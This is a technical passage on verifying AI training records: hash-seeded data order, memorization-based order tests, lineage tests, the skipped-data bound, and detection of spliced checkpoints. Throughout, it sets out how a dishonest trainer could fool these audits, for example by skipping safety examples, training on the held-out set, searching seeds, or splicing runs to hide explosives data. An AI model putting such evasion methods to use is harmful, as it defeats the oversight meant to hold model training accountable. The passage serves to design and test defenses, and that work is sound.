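H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points in some initial order, and ∘ joins items end to end. The trainer picks r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Two public pseudorandom generators then expand the seed into long random-looking outputs, which give the starting weights W₀ and the order of the data. The last points in this order become the held-out set, so the trainer cannot choose a convenient one. A verifier who has only the hashes of the data can recompute the seed and check the starting weights and the order. Choi and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure that lets the trainer prove that one item belongs to the dataset without revealing the rest.

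The seed is computed from the dataset, so misreporting even one word of the data changes the entire reported order. Suppose the trainer used 350 recipes and 50 pages on explosives, in the order computed from those 400 items, and then reports harmless recipes in place of the 50 pages. If the trainer could choose the order, it would leave the 350 real recipes where they were, and most of the diagonal would remain. But the altered dataset gives a new seed, and therefore an unrelated order. With four segments, only about a quarter of the 350 real recipes will land in their true segments by chance, so the checkpoints will fit the reported order no better than a random one.

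The rule also blocks two known ways of making a false record that survives retraining. In an initialization attack, the trainer picks convenient starting weights, such as ones already close to the final model, and passes them off as random. The rule prevents this because the seed determines the starting weights. In a synthetic-data or reordering attack, the trainer creates or arranges data so that each training step moves the weights toward a chosen target. To design such a batch, the trainer has to know what the weights will be when the batch is used. Those weights depend on the seed, through the starting weights and the earlier batches, but the seed itself depends on the batch the trainer has yet to design.

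Choi and colleagues mention a possible way around this in a footnote to the July 2023 preprint, which the conference version leaves out. Data that pushed almost any weights in the same direction would work even if the current weights were unknown, but they knew of no way to make such data.

Later systems commit to the order in other ways. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the model's owner publishes a commitment to the task, including the random seeds and data order, before training starts. This stops anyone from fitting the order to finished checkpoints, but the owner still chooses the order. In the public mode of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a published seed and the step number fully determine which data is used at each step. In *SciCheck*, the trainer records a hash of each epoch's checkpoints and batch order on a public ledger. The verifier then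 chooses which segments to retrain using randomness generated afterward, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The hash seed of Choi and colleagues needs no ledger or advance publication, because anyone with the data can recompute it later.

Computing the seed requires a dataset that exists before training starts. If the data arrives in installments, the trainer can compute a new seed for each one, as long as each installment is too large for anyone to try all the relevant orders. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions produce the data during training.

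### From a matching order to a particular dataset

Choi and colleagues conclude that if the checkpoints match the committed order better than a random one, no one could feasibly find another dataset that would produce these checkpoints through truthful training. To get from there to the claim that the trainer used exactly the reported data, the verifier needs a chain of premises:

1. The checkpoints fit the reported order better than a random order.
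2. The reported order is the one that the seed produces from the reported dataset.
3. A trainer cannot construct a dataset whose committed order fits checkpoints that already exist.
4. The trainer therefore settled on the dataset before training and followed its order.
5. In following the order, it used all of the reported data and nothing else.
6. No other dataset, used under the same rules, would lead to the same final weights.

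The verifier can establish the fit and the order by calculation. The claim that nobody can construct a fitting dataset afterwards depends on the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a truly random function that everyone can query but nobody can predict. Under this idealization, a trainer looking for a dataset with a suitable order could do no better than guess and check.

Real hash functions are fixed programs, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nothing real fully satisfies the random-oracle model. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* proves that some encryption and signature schemes are secure in this model but insecure when any actual function replaces the oracle, but those schemes were constructed to make that point. *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* (2020) calls the method a heuristic with known counterexamples and notes that practical systems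 have relied on it for years. Other parts of the argument are probably weaker than its reliance on this model.

The trainer can do a lot of guessing and checking. The number r alone allows about 4.3 billion seeds, and the trainer can get more by listing the data in a different initial order or adding a space to one text. If it already has checkpoints from a secret run, it can measure a harmless dataset once at each checkpoint, then try seeds until an order happens to fit the measurements.

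This search would work for the 400 recipes. A rough calculation suggests that the best of 4.3 billion random orders would put about 250 of them above the median, and the coin calculation gives that result a probability of less than one in a million. With ten million texts, the same search would raise the share above the median from 50% to only about 50.1%, which a sample of 1,080 points could not distinguish from chance. The defense therefore depends on a large dataset and on the verifier choosing its sample after it receives the record, because a trainer that knew the sample in advance would have to fit only those points. Each new seed also changes the starting weights, so the trainer would have to explain how training led from those weights to its existing W₁.

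The premise that the trainer used all of the reported data and nothing else is much weaker, because the test detects a tendency and partial compliance is enough to produce one. Suppose the trainer plans its lie before training. It assembles 400 harmless recipes, computes their seed, and trains in the resulting order, but replaces 50 recipes with the pages on explosives. The seed and starting weights are correct, and the other 350 recipes produce a clear diagonal. A later section covers the bound on skipped data, which addresses the missing recipes.

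The trainer could also use all the declared data and secretly add more. Choi and colleagues point out that a trainer could prepare two datasets, alternate between batches from each, and report only one. They class this as undisclosed data, which their uniqueness argument does not exclude because the training was not truthful. Liu and Sharma likewise object that memorization of the declared data, even in the right order, does not rule out additional secret data.

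### Whether another run could end in the same weights

The last premise is that a trainer cannot feasibly reach the forbidden run's final weights through a second, honest run on a harmless dataset, with the starting weights and data order taken from its seed. If it could, the record of the second run would be genuine in every respect, and neither the order test nor retraining could reveal a fault in it.

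For very simple models, it is feasible to find two different datasets that produce the same trained model. Suppose a model predicts a roast's cooking time by multiplying its weight in kilograms by a single number w. If one dataset contains roasts of 1 and 2 kilograms that take 40 and 80 minutes, training moves w to 40 from any starting value. A dataset with roasts of 3 and 4 kilograms that take 120 and 160 minutes also leads to 40. The two datasets have different seeds, but this doesn't change the result. Choi and colleagues say the defense is impossible for linear models in general, because every starting point leads to about the same solution.

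They argue that large neural networks are different because each has an enormous number of equivalent solutions. The network's layers contain hidden units, which compute intermediate values and pass them on. If two units in a layer swap places along with all their connections, the weights change but the output does not. A layer with b hidden units has b! equivalent arrangements, or about 10¹⁵⁸ for 100 units.

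The argument then has three steps:

- Two starting points that differ only in the arrangement of the hidden units are equally likely, because the usual random initializations treat all units in a layer alike.
- Training preserves the arrangement. If training on a given data sequence leads from W₀ to W, then training on it from a rearranged W₀ leads to W with the same rearrangement. All these endpoints are therefore equally likely too.
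- If any two of these endpoints are more than 2r apart, at most one of them can lie within a distance r of the trainer's target.

The last step follows from the triangle inequality. Let A be the target, B an endpoint within r of it, and C any other endpoint. Then

distance(A, C) ≥ distance(B, C) − distance(A, B) > 2r − r = r

A random starting point therefore has at most a one-in-k chance of leading close to the target, where k is the number of endpoints this far apart. If k is near the number of possible arrangements, no amount of searching through seeds will help.

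*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses the same symmetry to test whether two models have a common origin. It confirms that standard initializations have the symmetry and that common training methods such as Adam preserve it. A method that set each hidden unit's learning rate according to its position in the layer would not preserve it.

The argument assumes that the endpoints are far apart, which is not always true. Choi and colleagues give a counterexample with a two-layer network. If every correct answer in the training data is zero, training can drive all the weights to zero from any starting point, and rearranging the hidden units then leaves the weights unchanged. They call their argument informal and leave open which conditions would exclude such cases. A verifier can check the assumption for a particular model by rearranging the hidden units of its final weights in various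 ways and measuring the distances between the results. Large distances would support the assumption for that model, but would not prove that there is no clever way to find a second dataset.

### Segments and single steps

The seed assigns every data point an exact place in the order, but the test can only check whether the point belongs to the right segment. If the trainer of the recipe model shuffled recipes 101 to 200, W₂ would still show recent memorization of all of them. The GPT-2 run had 1,000 training steps per segment, so many changes in order could go undetected.

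This also leaves a gap in the defense against reordering attacks. Committing to a data order is meant to stop the trainer from rearranging data in response to the current weights, but the memorization test would not detect rearrangement within a segment. The verifier has to retrain the segment to check the order within it.

The test needs at least two checkpoints in every pass through the data. With only one, the segment would be the whole dataset. Every possible order would put every point in it, so half the points would lie above the median whether or not the trainer reported the order truthfully. With two, a false order places about half the points in the wrong segment. More frequent checkpoints locate each point more precisely, but they need more storage and leave fewer points per segment to sample.

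Checking the order step by step requires a record of each step. Liu and Sharma propose a system that logs hashes of the data batch at every update, and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after. This system has to run alongside training from the start. The order test can instead use the checkpoints that developers already save, provided the trainer took its starting weights and data order from the seed.

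## Testing data order from the final model alone

The order test compares neighboring checkpoints, so it works only if the trainer kept them and will share them. When only the final model is available, anyone who knows the data order can check whether the model predicts text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The model should do so because its memory of a segment fades gradually.

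Kuditipudi and colleagues call this effect palimpsestic memorization, after the palimpsest, a reused parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible beneath the new. They used it to build a test for a developer that has released a model's weights and might suspect that another company's chatbot is a modified copy. A verifier can apply the same test to a training record by treating the trainer's own final model as the suspected copy.

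*The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, by Potts (2026), a co-author of the test, shows the effect in a plot that the original paper left out. The plot tracks the average loss on five groups of training examples, from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. At every checkpoint, among the groups the model has already trained on, the loss is lower for more recent groups. For a model that trained in a different order, the five curves coincide. The developers of Pythia had earlier reported that the texts their models could recite verbatim came evenly from all parts of training. Potts thinks their criterion hid the trend, because verbatim recall counts a near miss as a complete miss.

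### Correlating position with likelihood

The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw n examples at random from the training record and note each one's position in the order.
2. Compute the log-likelihood that the suspect model gives each example, which is minus the loss.
3. Rank the examples by position and by log-likelihood, and compute the Spearman correlation ρ between the two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.
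4. Compute the probability that an unrelated model would reach a correlation at least this high.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the trainer's shuffle. This also holds for a model trained on the same texts in a different random order, so the test identifies a particular training run rather than a dataset. Under the null hypothesis, ρ has mean zero and standard error 1/√(n − 1).

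Suppose ρ is 0.02 over 100,000 examples. The standard error is about 0.0032, so the correlation is 6.3 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about one in eight billion. Over 1,000 examples, the same correlation would be only 0.6 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.26. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically measured correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.001, a tester would need about 40 million examples to reach 6.3 standard errors.

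Without earlier checkpoints, the tester cannot use the memorization delta to correct for how hard each text is to predict. The tester can instead subtract the text's log-likelihood under a reference model, which must be independent of the data order.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the reference model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights on 20 million tokens of its own training data. Without a reference, the p-value was 0.21. With a Pythia model of the same size, trained on nearly the same data in another order, it was 8 × 10⁻²⁰. With Meta's Llama 3 8B, from a different family, it was 0.008. A verifier who examines a proprietary model may have no similar model to use as a reference.

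### Why shuffling makes the p-value exact

Suppose the suspect model assigns the lowest likelihood to fish sauce out of four recipes, followed by soup, pancakes and boiled rice. Four recipes can be ordered in 24 ways. If the trainer shuffled them and the suspect model is unrelated to the run, all 24 orders were equally likely, and only one matches the model's ranking exactly. An unrelated model therefore has a 1/24 chance, or about 4%, of reaching a correlation of 1.

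This calculation does not depend on the recipes' content, because the shuffle assigns positions without regard to it. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that, for any statistic, the real order is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks when it is ranked together with m simulated shuffles. For the Spearman correlation, a standard formula gives the p-value without simulation.

Methods that compare the outputs of two models have no such guarantee. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested one of these methods on Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights. Two models from separate runs on similar data had a similarity score of 0.80, while one of these models and its own fine-tuned version scored only 0.77.

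Like the test with checkpoints, this one needs a committed data order. Otherwise, an attacker could sort its data by likelihood under a rival's model, present this as its own training order, and claim that the rival copied its model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) lists such false lineage claims backed by forged evidence as one of two main threats to methods for tracing a model's descent.

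### Results on released models

Kuditipudi and colleagues used Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models because the training order of both is public. They tested 41 models that the institute or other developers had derived from these, mostly by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized dataset). In the paper's tables, all but seven had p-values of at most 10⁻⁸, although the abstract reports six exceptions. Models unrelated to the Pythia runs had p-values above 0.1.

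Four of the exceptions are Pythia derivatives with 1.4 billion weights. For three of them, the p-value was between 0.03 and 0.64, so the test found little or no evidence. Fine-tuning had also damaged these three models, whose loss on text like their original training data was 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. The other three exceptions are OLMo derivatives, and their p-values are still below 2 × 10⁻⁵.

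The test also found what looks like a false claim about a model's training data. According to its documentation, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights trained on the deduplicated version of the Pile. Its likelihoods showed no correlation with the order of that data (p = 0.91), but a clear one with the order of the version that still contained duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Kuditipudi and colleagues suspect that the model, which researchers had been using to study how training works, is mislabeled.

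The paper is inconsistent about how much text this took. Its appendix gives 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for the Pythia derivatives, or 6.4 million tokens, while the main text gives 100,000 tokens. For most OLMo models, the appendix gives a million sequences. Computing likelihoods for that many sequences takes about 75 minutes on one A100 GPU for a model with 6.9 billion weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test of similar size through a commercial service would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

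### Fine-tuning, further training and averaging

The table shows how well the correlation survived various kinds of later training. Where the appendix and the main text give different token counts, the table uses those from the appendix.

| Model | Training after the tested data | Tokens used in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | None | 6.4 million | 10⁻¹⁸⁴ |
| Pythia 12B | Fine-tuning on human preferences | 6.4 million | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
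| Pythia 6.9B | 70,000 more steps, as many as before | 2.6 million | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| OLMo 2 7B | Fine-tuning into a chat model | 64 million | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| OLMo 7B | 544 billion more tokens | 64 million | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 2.3 trillion more tokens | 256 million | below 10⁻⁴ |

The evidence is thinner for weight averaging. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested model soups, which average the weights of several fine-tuned models, along with other derivatives, but they do not report separate p-values for the soups. The correlation probably survives, because models fine-tuned from the same base share most of what the base learned, and averaging should preserve what they share.

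*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding on fine-tuning but also shows that a recency trend is not inevitable. The researchers repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B with some 7,800 added documents and compared the result with the official run, which had used the same data order without the added documents. After the full training that turns the model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect of seeing a document once remained. But this effect shows only whether the model trained on a document, not when.

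The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage. Training on documents from the first 4,000 steps raised their log-likelihood by up to 0.084 per token, but only 21% of that gain remained at the end. For documents from after step 20,000, the gain was only 0.022, but 82% of it remained. Both groups ended with a gain of about 0.018. Over the first 90% of the stage, however, later documents had slightly larger final gains. By a rough calculation from the published interval, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, which the order test could detect. But Banaei and colleagues had a nearly ideal reference model, and they warn that another learning-rate schedule would give a different pattern. An honest trainer's final model might show no positive correlation, so a high p-value does not refute a training record.

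The test also has little power against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers without copying its weights. Potts reports pilot experiments that found a signal only with enormous numbers of answers, possibly as much text as the original training data. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks* (2026) likewise finds lineage checks unreliable for models made this way. Potts leaves open whether someone could easily hide a copied model from the test. *Stemma* (2026), which proposes another method for tracing models through their outputs, does not cover suspect models that someone has adapted to evade it.

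### Working from text alone

When a service returns text but no probabilities, the tester can submit the first 16 tokens of a training example and check whether the service produces the correct next token. One attempt per example gives only a crude estimate of the probability, but the test still gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ across three million of OLMo 7B's training examples.

If the tester cannot query the model and has only text that it wrote, such as social media posts, the task is much harder. Models sometimes repeat phrases from their training data, especially recent data. Kuditipudi and colleagues counted the sequences of up to eight tokens that a text shared with each training batch, and correlated the counts with the order of the batches. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.002 with 6.4 million. After 43,000 more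 training steps, the median p-value was 0.29 even with 19 million tokens.

They also tried a method that needs much less text but some retraining. The tester returns to a late checkpoint and repeats the last few percent of training several times, each time with the data in a new random order. Text from the original model should be more probable under that model than under the retrained copies. With 320 tokens of text from a tiny model of three million weights, this gave p-values below 0.001. For OLMo 2, three versions of the last phase already existed, each with its own random order. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1B model and 0.001 for the 7B model, but results varied widely between trials. These p-values are approximate, because exact ones would require many more retrained copies.

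### Recency traces in activations

A model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text, may retain the order of its training, as its likelihoods may. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in six stages, each on questions and answers about a different group of famous people. They replaced the names with random strings so that the model could not use what it already knew. Then they gave the final model new questions about these strings and averaged its activations for each group. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay on a line in the order of training.

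A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy. It worked for people who were not in the probe's own training data. After the model trained for 30 more passes over a mixture of all six datasets, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the model's confidence or the size of the activations did not fully explain the result.

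A verifier of training records needs to know when the model trained on particular texts, but probes were much less reliable at this. In another experiment, every person appeared in both of two stages, with different questions in each. Probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased this signal completely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied only fine-tuning in separate blocks and left the order of pretraining data to future work. If shuffled pretraining leaves such a signal, a probe could replace the likelihood in the order test, because the guarantee from shuffling holds for any statistic. The verifier would have to train the probe on one part of the data and test it on another.

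### A model's descent and the truth of its record

A small p-value shows that a model is connected to a training run, most likely by descent, but a model can descend from a run whose record is false. The tests that use several checkpoints check whether each one came from the segment the record assigns to it.

The test can miss undisclosed training. The Pythia 6.9B model in the table had completed 140,000 steps, but the test used only the order of the first 70,000. If its trainer had reported only those 70,000 steps, the record would have omitted half of the training, and the p-value would still have been about 10⁻⁶⁶. Because the test still works after further training, it can help a developer trace a stolen model, but it is nearly useless for finding additional data.

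A weighted average of checkpoints can also pass this test but fail the checkpoint tests. Suppose the recipe trainer averages W₁ and W₃ and reports the result as W₂. The average is still derived from the run, so the likelihoods it assigns to the recipes should correlate with their training order. But training W₁ on recipes 101 to 200 did not produce it, and comparing it with the neighboring checkpoints may reveal this, as a later section on interpolated checkpoints explains.

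Omitted data weakens the correlation only in proportion to its share. In the case with a correlation of 0.02 over 100,000 examples, suppose the trainer had secretly replaced one in eight of the reported examples. The replaced examples would show no trend, so the correlation would fall to about 0.0175. That is still 5.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about one in 60 million.

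## Estimating how much claimed data was skipped

A trainer that skips part of a segment can still pass the order tests, because the model shows clear signs of memorizing the rest. To estimate how much is missing, Choi and colleagues look at the data points the model has memorized least. A point used in training is rarely memorized as little as the least-memorized tenth of held-out points. A skipped point is in effect held out, so it should fall in that range about one time in ten. The more often a segment's points fall there, the more of the segment the trainer may have skipped.

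### Counting the least-memorized points

For a checkpoint Wᵢ, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the memorization deltas of a sample of held-out points at Wᵢ.
2. Find the cutoff that has a share p of these deltas below it, for example a tenth.
3. Compute the deltas of a random sample of the data reported for segment i.
4. Find the share of this sample that lies below the cutoff. This is the fraction below the quantile, or FBQ.
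5. Divide it by the corresponding share of the held-out points, which is p.

The result is the skipped-data bound:

λ = FBQ(segment i) / FBQ(held-out set)

If 12 of 1,000 sampled points lie below the cutoff and p is 0.1, then λ = 0.012 / 0.1 = 0.12. The trainer skipped at most about 12% of the segment if the assumptions below hold.

The test uses the low end of the scale because few trained points fall there. If 80% of a segment's points lie above the held-out median, the other 20% give a λ of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 at p = 0.5, even if the trainer skipped nothing. In the clearest GPT-2 segments, only about one point in a thousand lay below the held-out tenth percentile, which gives a λ of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. Choi and colleagues advise keeping p far below 0.5 and repeating the test with several values to check that the result does not depend on p.

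The sign of the delta matters when implementing the test from the published formulas. The printed condition counts a point if at most a share p of held-out points have a larger delta. If the delta is the rise in the memorization score, as in the main text, this selects the most memorized points. It selects the least memorized points, as intended, only if the delta is the change in loss, L(d, Wᵢ) − L(d, Wᵢ₋₁), as in an appendix to the conference version. The July 2023 preprint by Choi and colleagues has the same condition but lacks that appendix. For p = 0.1, the intended rule counts a point if its loss improved less than the loss on about 90% of held-out points. The verifier can use raw losses because subtracting the held-out average shifts every point equally, so the ranking doesn't change.

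### Deriving the bound

Let κ be the share of the segment that the trainer skipped, and q the share of points below the cutoff in an honestly trained segment. The derivation makes two assumptions:

- The trainer chose the skipped points at random, so they fall below the cutoff as often as held-out points do, with frequency p.
- Skipping does not move the cutoff, so the remaining points still fall below it with frequency q.

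The segment is then a mixture of two groups:

FBQ(segment i) = κp + (1 − κ)q

Dividing by p gives

λ = κ + (1 − κ)q/p ≥ κ

The last term cannot be negative, so λ is at least as large as the skipped share. This bound holds even without the second assumption, because if skipping moves the cutoff, the last term changes but never drops below zero.

Suppose p is 0.1 and 1% of the points in an honest segment fall below the cutoff.

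| Share skipped | Share of points below the cutoff | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 1.45% | 0.145 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 95% | 9.55% | 0.955 |

The bound is loose when the trainer skipped little. A λ of 0.10 is compatible with a completely honest segment, but a verifier who sees only this number cannot rule out that 10% is missing. If the verifier knows the value λ₀ that an honest segment would give, it can solve the equation for κ:

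κ = (λ − λ₀) / (1 − λ₀)

For a λ of 0.145, this gives 0.045 / 0.9, or 5%. The verifier could measure λ₀ on a segment it has retrained itself. Using neighboring segments in the record would take less compute, but the estimate would be misleading if the trainer skipped the same share of data in every segment.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, use similar reasoning to estimate what share of a collection a model trained on. They rank each text among texts the model has certainly not seen. Unseen texts are spread evenly over the ranks, while training texts become rare toward the least-memorized end, so the density of texts at that end indicates the unseen share. Storey's estimator, a standard tool for this purpose, averages the density over a fixed range such as the last tenth, and λ has the same form. Liu and colleagues point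 out that this average overstates the unseen share because the range still contains some training texts, so they estimate the density at the very end instead. A verifier who only wants an upper limit can accept the overstatement, since the true share is still below it. When some known training texts are available, Liu and colleagues replace the limit with an estimate based on average scores. Their formula reduces to the one for κ above if a point's score is whether it falls below the cutoff.

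### Results for GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues simulated skipping 0, 5, 50 and 95% of the data in their GPT-2 run. They computed λ at each checkpoint from 1% of the data, with 20 random seeds. For honest segments, λ gave a tight limit on how much was skipped, and it consistently distinguished these segments from those with even 5% missing. When half of a segment was missing, its deltas formed two humps, one for the trained points and one for the skipped points. λ roughly measures the relative size of the second hump. They describe the results as robust to values of p from 0.01 to 0.5, especially when nothing was missing.

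Neither version of the paper explains how it simulated the skipping. If it mixed held-out text into honest segments instead of training the model on less data, the experiment satisfied both assumptions automatically. The experiment would then show that the counting works, but not that a model trained on half a segment behaves as the derivation assumes.

Detecting a small skipped share also requires a reasonably large sample. With the numbers in the table, a sample of 1,000 points has about 10 below the cutoff if no data was skipped and 14 or 15 if 5% was. Chance variation is typically three or four points, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. With 10,000 points, the expected counts are 100 and 145, and chance variation is only 10 to 12 points.

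The test failed on the Pythia model with 70 million weights. Midway through training, the lowest share of any segment's points below the held-out tenth percentile was about 6%, judging by the color scale of the published plot. This gives a λ of 0.6 with nothing skipped, and skipping 5% would raise it only to 0.62. By the end of training the lowest share was about 9.4%, so even a segment used in full looked almost entirely skipped. A larger sample would not help, because the trained and skipped points have nearly the same deltas.

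For the models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, λ again gave a tight upper bound in honest segments. Choi and colleagues ran these tests only on checkpoints from the middle of training. The appendix plots for all models mislabel λ as a lower bound, but the captions correctly label it an upper bound.

With the 1B model, they also tested how far apart the checkpoints can be. λ rises with the distance, presumably because the model has begun to forget the start of a long segment by the time the trainer saves the next checkpoint. At 5,000 steps between checkpoints, honest segments had a λ of only about 0.05 for p = 0.1 and p = 0.2. A trainer could therefore save about 29 checkpoints instead of 143 over the whole Pythia run. But a segment of 5,000 steps contains about 10 billion tokens, so a 5% limit would let a trainer skip about 500 million of them.

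### When the estimate is too low

λ is an upper limit only if skipped points fall below the cutoff at least as often as held-out points do. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the actual frequency may differ from p, and that λ fell below the true share in some of their GPT-2 results. Suppose half of a segment is missing, and 8% of the skipped points lie below the cutoff instead of 10%. If only 0.1% of the trained points do, FBQ is 0.0405 and λ is 0.405, although the true share is 0.5.

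Strong memorization in an honest segment makes λ smaller and therefore more useful, but it also shrinks the term (1 − κ)q/p, which would otherwise offset such errors. A verifier should treat λ as an estimate with a margin of error in both directions.

The error can be much larger if the trainer does not skip at random. Suppose segment 2 contains many near-identical pancake recipes. The trainer uses a few of them and skips the rest, which improve almost as much as if the model had trained on them. If half of the segment is missing but only 2% of the skipped recipes fall below the cutoff, then with q = 0.01 the result is

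λ = (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.1 = 0.15

The verifier would conclude that at most 15% is missing. This trainer has misreported its data, but the skipped recipes would have taught the model little it did not learn from the others. The lie helps a company that wants to save computing power more than one that wants to keep certain knowledge out of its model.

A trainer who wants to avoid safety training would skip only the safety examples. If these make up 3% of a segment, skipping all of them would raise λ by about 0.03 at most, which is easy to overlook. A verifier who suspects this could compute λ for the safety examples alone, using held-out safety examples as the baseline. If the trainer skipped the whole category, λ should be close to 1. The held-out set must therefore contain enough examples of every category the verifier wants to check.

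### Reliance on the held-out set

The skipped-data bound needs data the model has never trained on, whereas the order test compares a segment with the rest of the training data. Other training segments are a poor substitute for unseen data because the model is still forgetting the most recent ones, whose deltas are often negative. Including those deltas would lower the cutoff and make skipped points look memorized.

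For the same reason, a trainer can hide skipping by secretly training on the held-out set during segment 1. The model is then forgetting those recipes by W₂, so the cutoff drops. If only 2% of unseen recipes, and hardly any trained ones, lie below the lowered cutoff, λ is about 0.1 instead of 0.5 when half of segment 2 is missing. Training on the held-out recipes during segment 2 instead raises their deltas at W₂ along with those of the reported recipes. The cutoff then rises too, and λ approaches 1 even for an honest segment, which makes the trainer look worse.

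The committed data order stops the trainer from choosing which points to hold out, but not from training on them. Training on them should noticeably lower the held-out loss at W₁, although the trainer could make the drop less conspicuous by spreading the held-out data over several segments.

The verifier could instead use texts that the trainer cannot have had. Liu and colleagues suggest private documents or data created after the model's training. The trainer cannot tamper with these texts, but they may differ from the training data in topic or style, and Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the known unseen texts have the same distribution as the unseen texts under test. A held-out set from the committed order meets this requirement because it is a random part of the same dataset.

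Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, show how a mismatched baseline can distort the estimate. They estimated what share of 1,000 images a model had trained on, using either real held-out images or synthetic variants of the images under test as the baseline. For a diffusion model with 4.1 billion weights, one method's average error rose from 0.065 with real images to 0.182 with synthetic ones. Across the models, the synthetic baseline made the estimates too high when the true share was small. In a check for skipped data, this error would favor the trainer by understating how much it skipped. Processing the images under test to give them similar artifacts reduced the bias for most models but raised the diffusion model's error to 0.279. These experiments used image generators, and the errors may differ in size for language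 models, but the bound there also depends on a matching baseline.

### Why a high value is not proof

A λ of 0.55 can mean that the trainer skipped half of the segment, as in the table, but an honest segment can also produce it if the model memorized the data so weakly that 5.5% of the trained points fall below the cutoff. Weak memorization is likely in a small model, in the first segment, or near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Łapacz and colleagues similarly report that their estimates become less stable when it is hard to tell from a model which data it trained on.

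Choi and colleagues therefore use a high λ only to select segments for retraining. The verifier sets the threshold based on how small an omission it wants to catch and how many segments it can retrain. If the trainer skipped data, retraining on the full segment should produce weights that differ from the reported ones. Choi and colleagues did not test this on skipped data, but infer it from an experiment in which a segment contained 50% more data than the record disclosed and retraining produced a visible discrepancy. Whether retraining would confirm a 5% omission, which λ can detect under good conditions, remains untested.

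## Detecting spliced and interpolated checkpoints

The order test and the skipped-data bound assume that each checkpoint was trained from the one before it. A dishonest trainer can violate this assumption by joining checkpoints from two separate training runs into a spliced record, or by filling part of the record with interpolated checkpoints, which are weighted averages of real ones.

### What a spliced record hides

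Suppose the trainer of the recipe model wants it to know about explosives. It computes the committed order for 400 harmless recipes, which fixes the starting weights W₀ and the four segments. Then it carries out two runs:

- Run A starts from W₀ and trains on segments 1 and 2.
- Run B trains on 200 pages about explosives, and then on segments 3 and 4.

The trainer reports W₀, W₁ and W₂ from run A, followed by W₃ and W₄ from run B. The finished model comes from run B, but the record omits the pages on explosives used early in that run. The same splice could hide extra computation above a legal threshold, or the fact that run B started from another company's weights. The trainer has to carry out run A solely to produce evidence for the false record.

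Choi and colleagues note that this attack on Proof-of-Learning was already known. It is dangerous because most of the record is true. Run A followed the committed order up to W₂, and run B followed it from segment 3 onward. Each checkpoint therefore shows the strongest memorization of its own segment, and the diagonal pattern looks normal on both sides of the join.

The order test probably passes at the join too, although Choi and colleagues do not discuss this. W₃ has just been trained on segment 3 and W₂ has not, so the deltas of segment 3 should be high. The join may even make the test easier to pass. The test compares segment 3 with the median of all the training data, and that median drops at W₃ because run B never trained on segments 1 and 2. The skipped-data bound might help detect the splice, although a high λ has many innocent causes. Two separately trained models differ more on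 individual texts than neighboring checkpoints of one run do, so the deltas of trained and held-out texts should overlap more at the join and raise λ.

### The memorization cutoff

The evidence of splicing is off the diagonal, in the memorization scores of checkpoints after the join on segments from before it. In an honest run, a segment's score falls gradually over later checkpoints. In the spliced record, the model after the join was never trained on segments 1 and 2, so their scores drop immediately to the held-out level, which is called the memorization cutoff.

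The table shows invented average scores for the recipe model. W₁ and W₂ are the same in both records.

| Segment | W₁ | W₂ | W₃, honest | W₄, honest | W₃, spliced | W₄, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

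Every segment scores 0.05 at its own checkpoint in both records. The records differ in the first two rows, where scores decline slowly in the honest record but fall to zero at W₃ and stay there in the spliced one.

Choi and colleagues identify the cutoff by looking at the heat map and do not propose a numerical test. A verifier could build one by comparing how well the model predicts earlier segments and segments it has not reached yet. Under a committed order, both are random parts of the same dataset, so they are equally difficult on average. An honest W₃ should predict segments 1 and 2 slightly better than segment 4, while the spliced W₃ should not.

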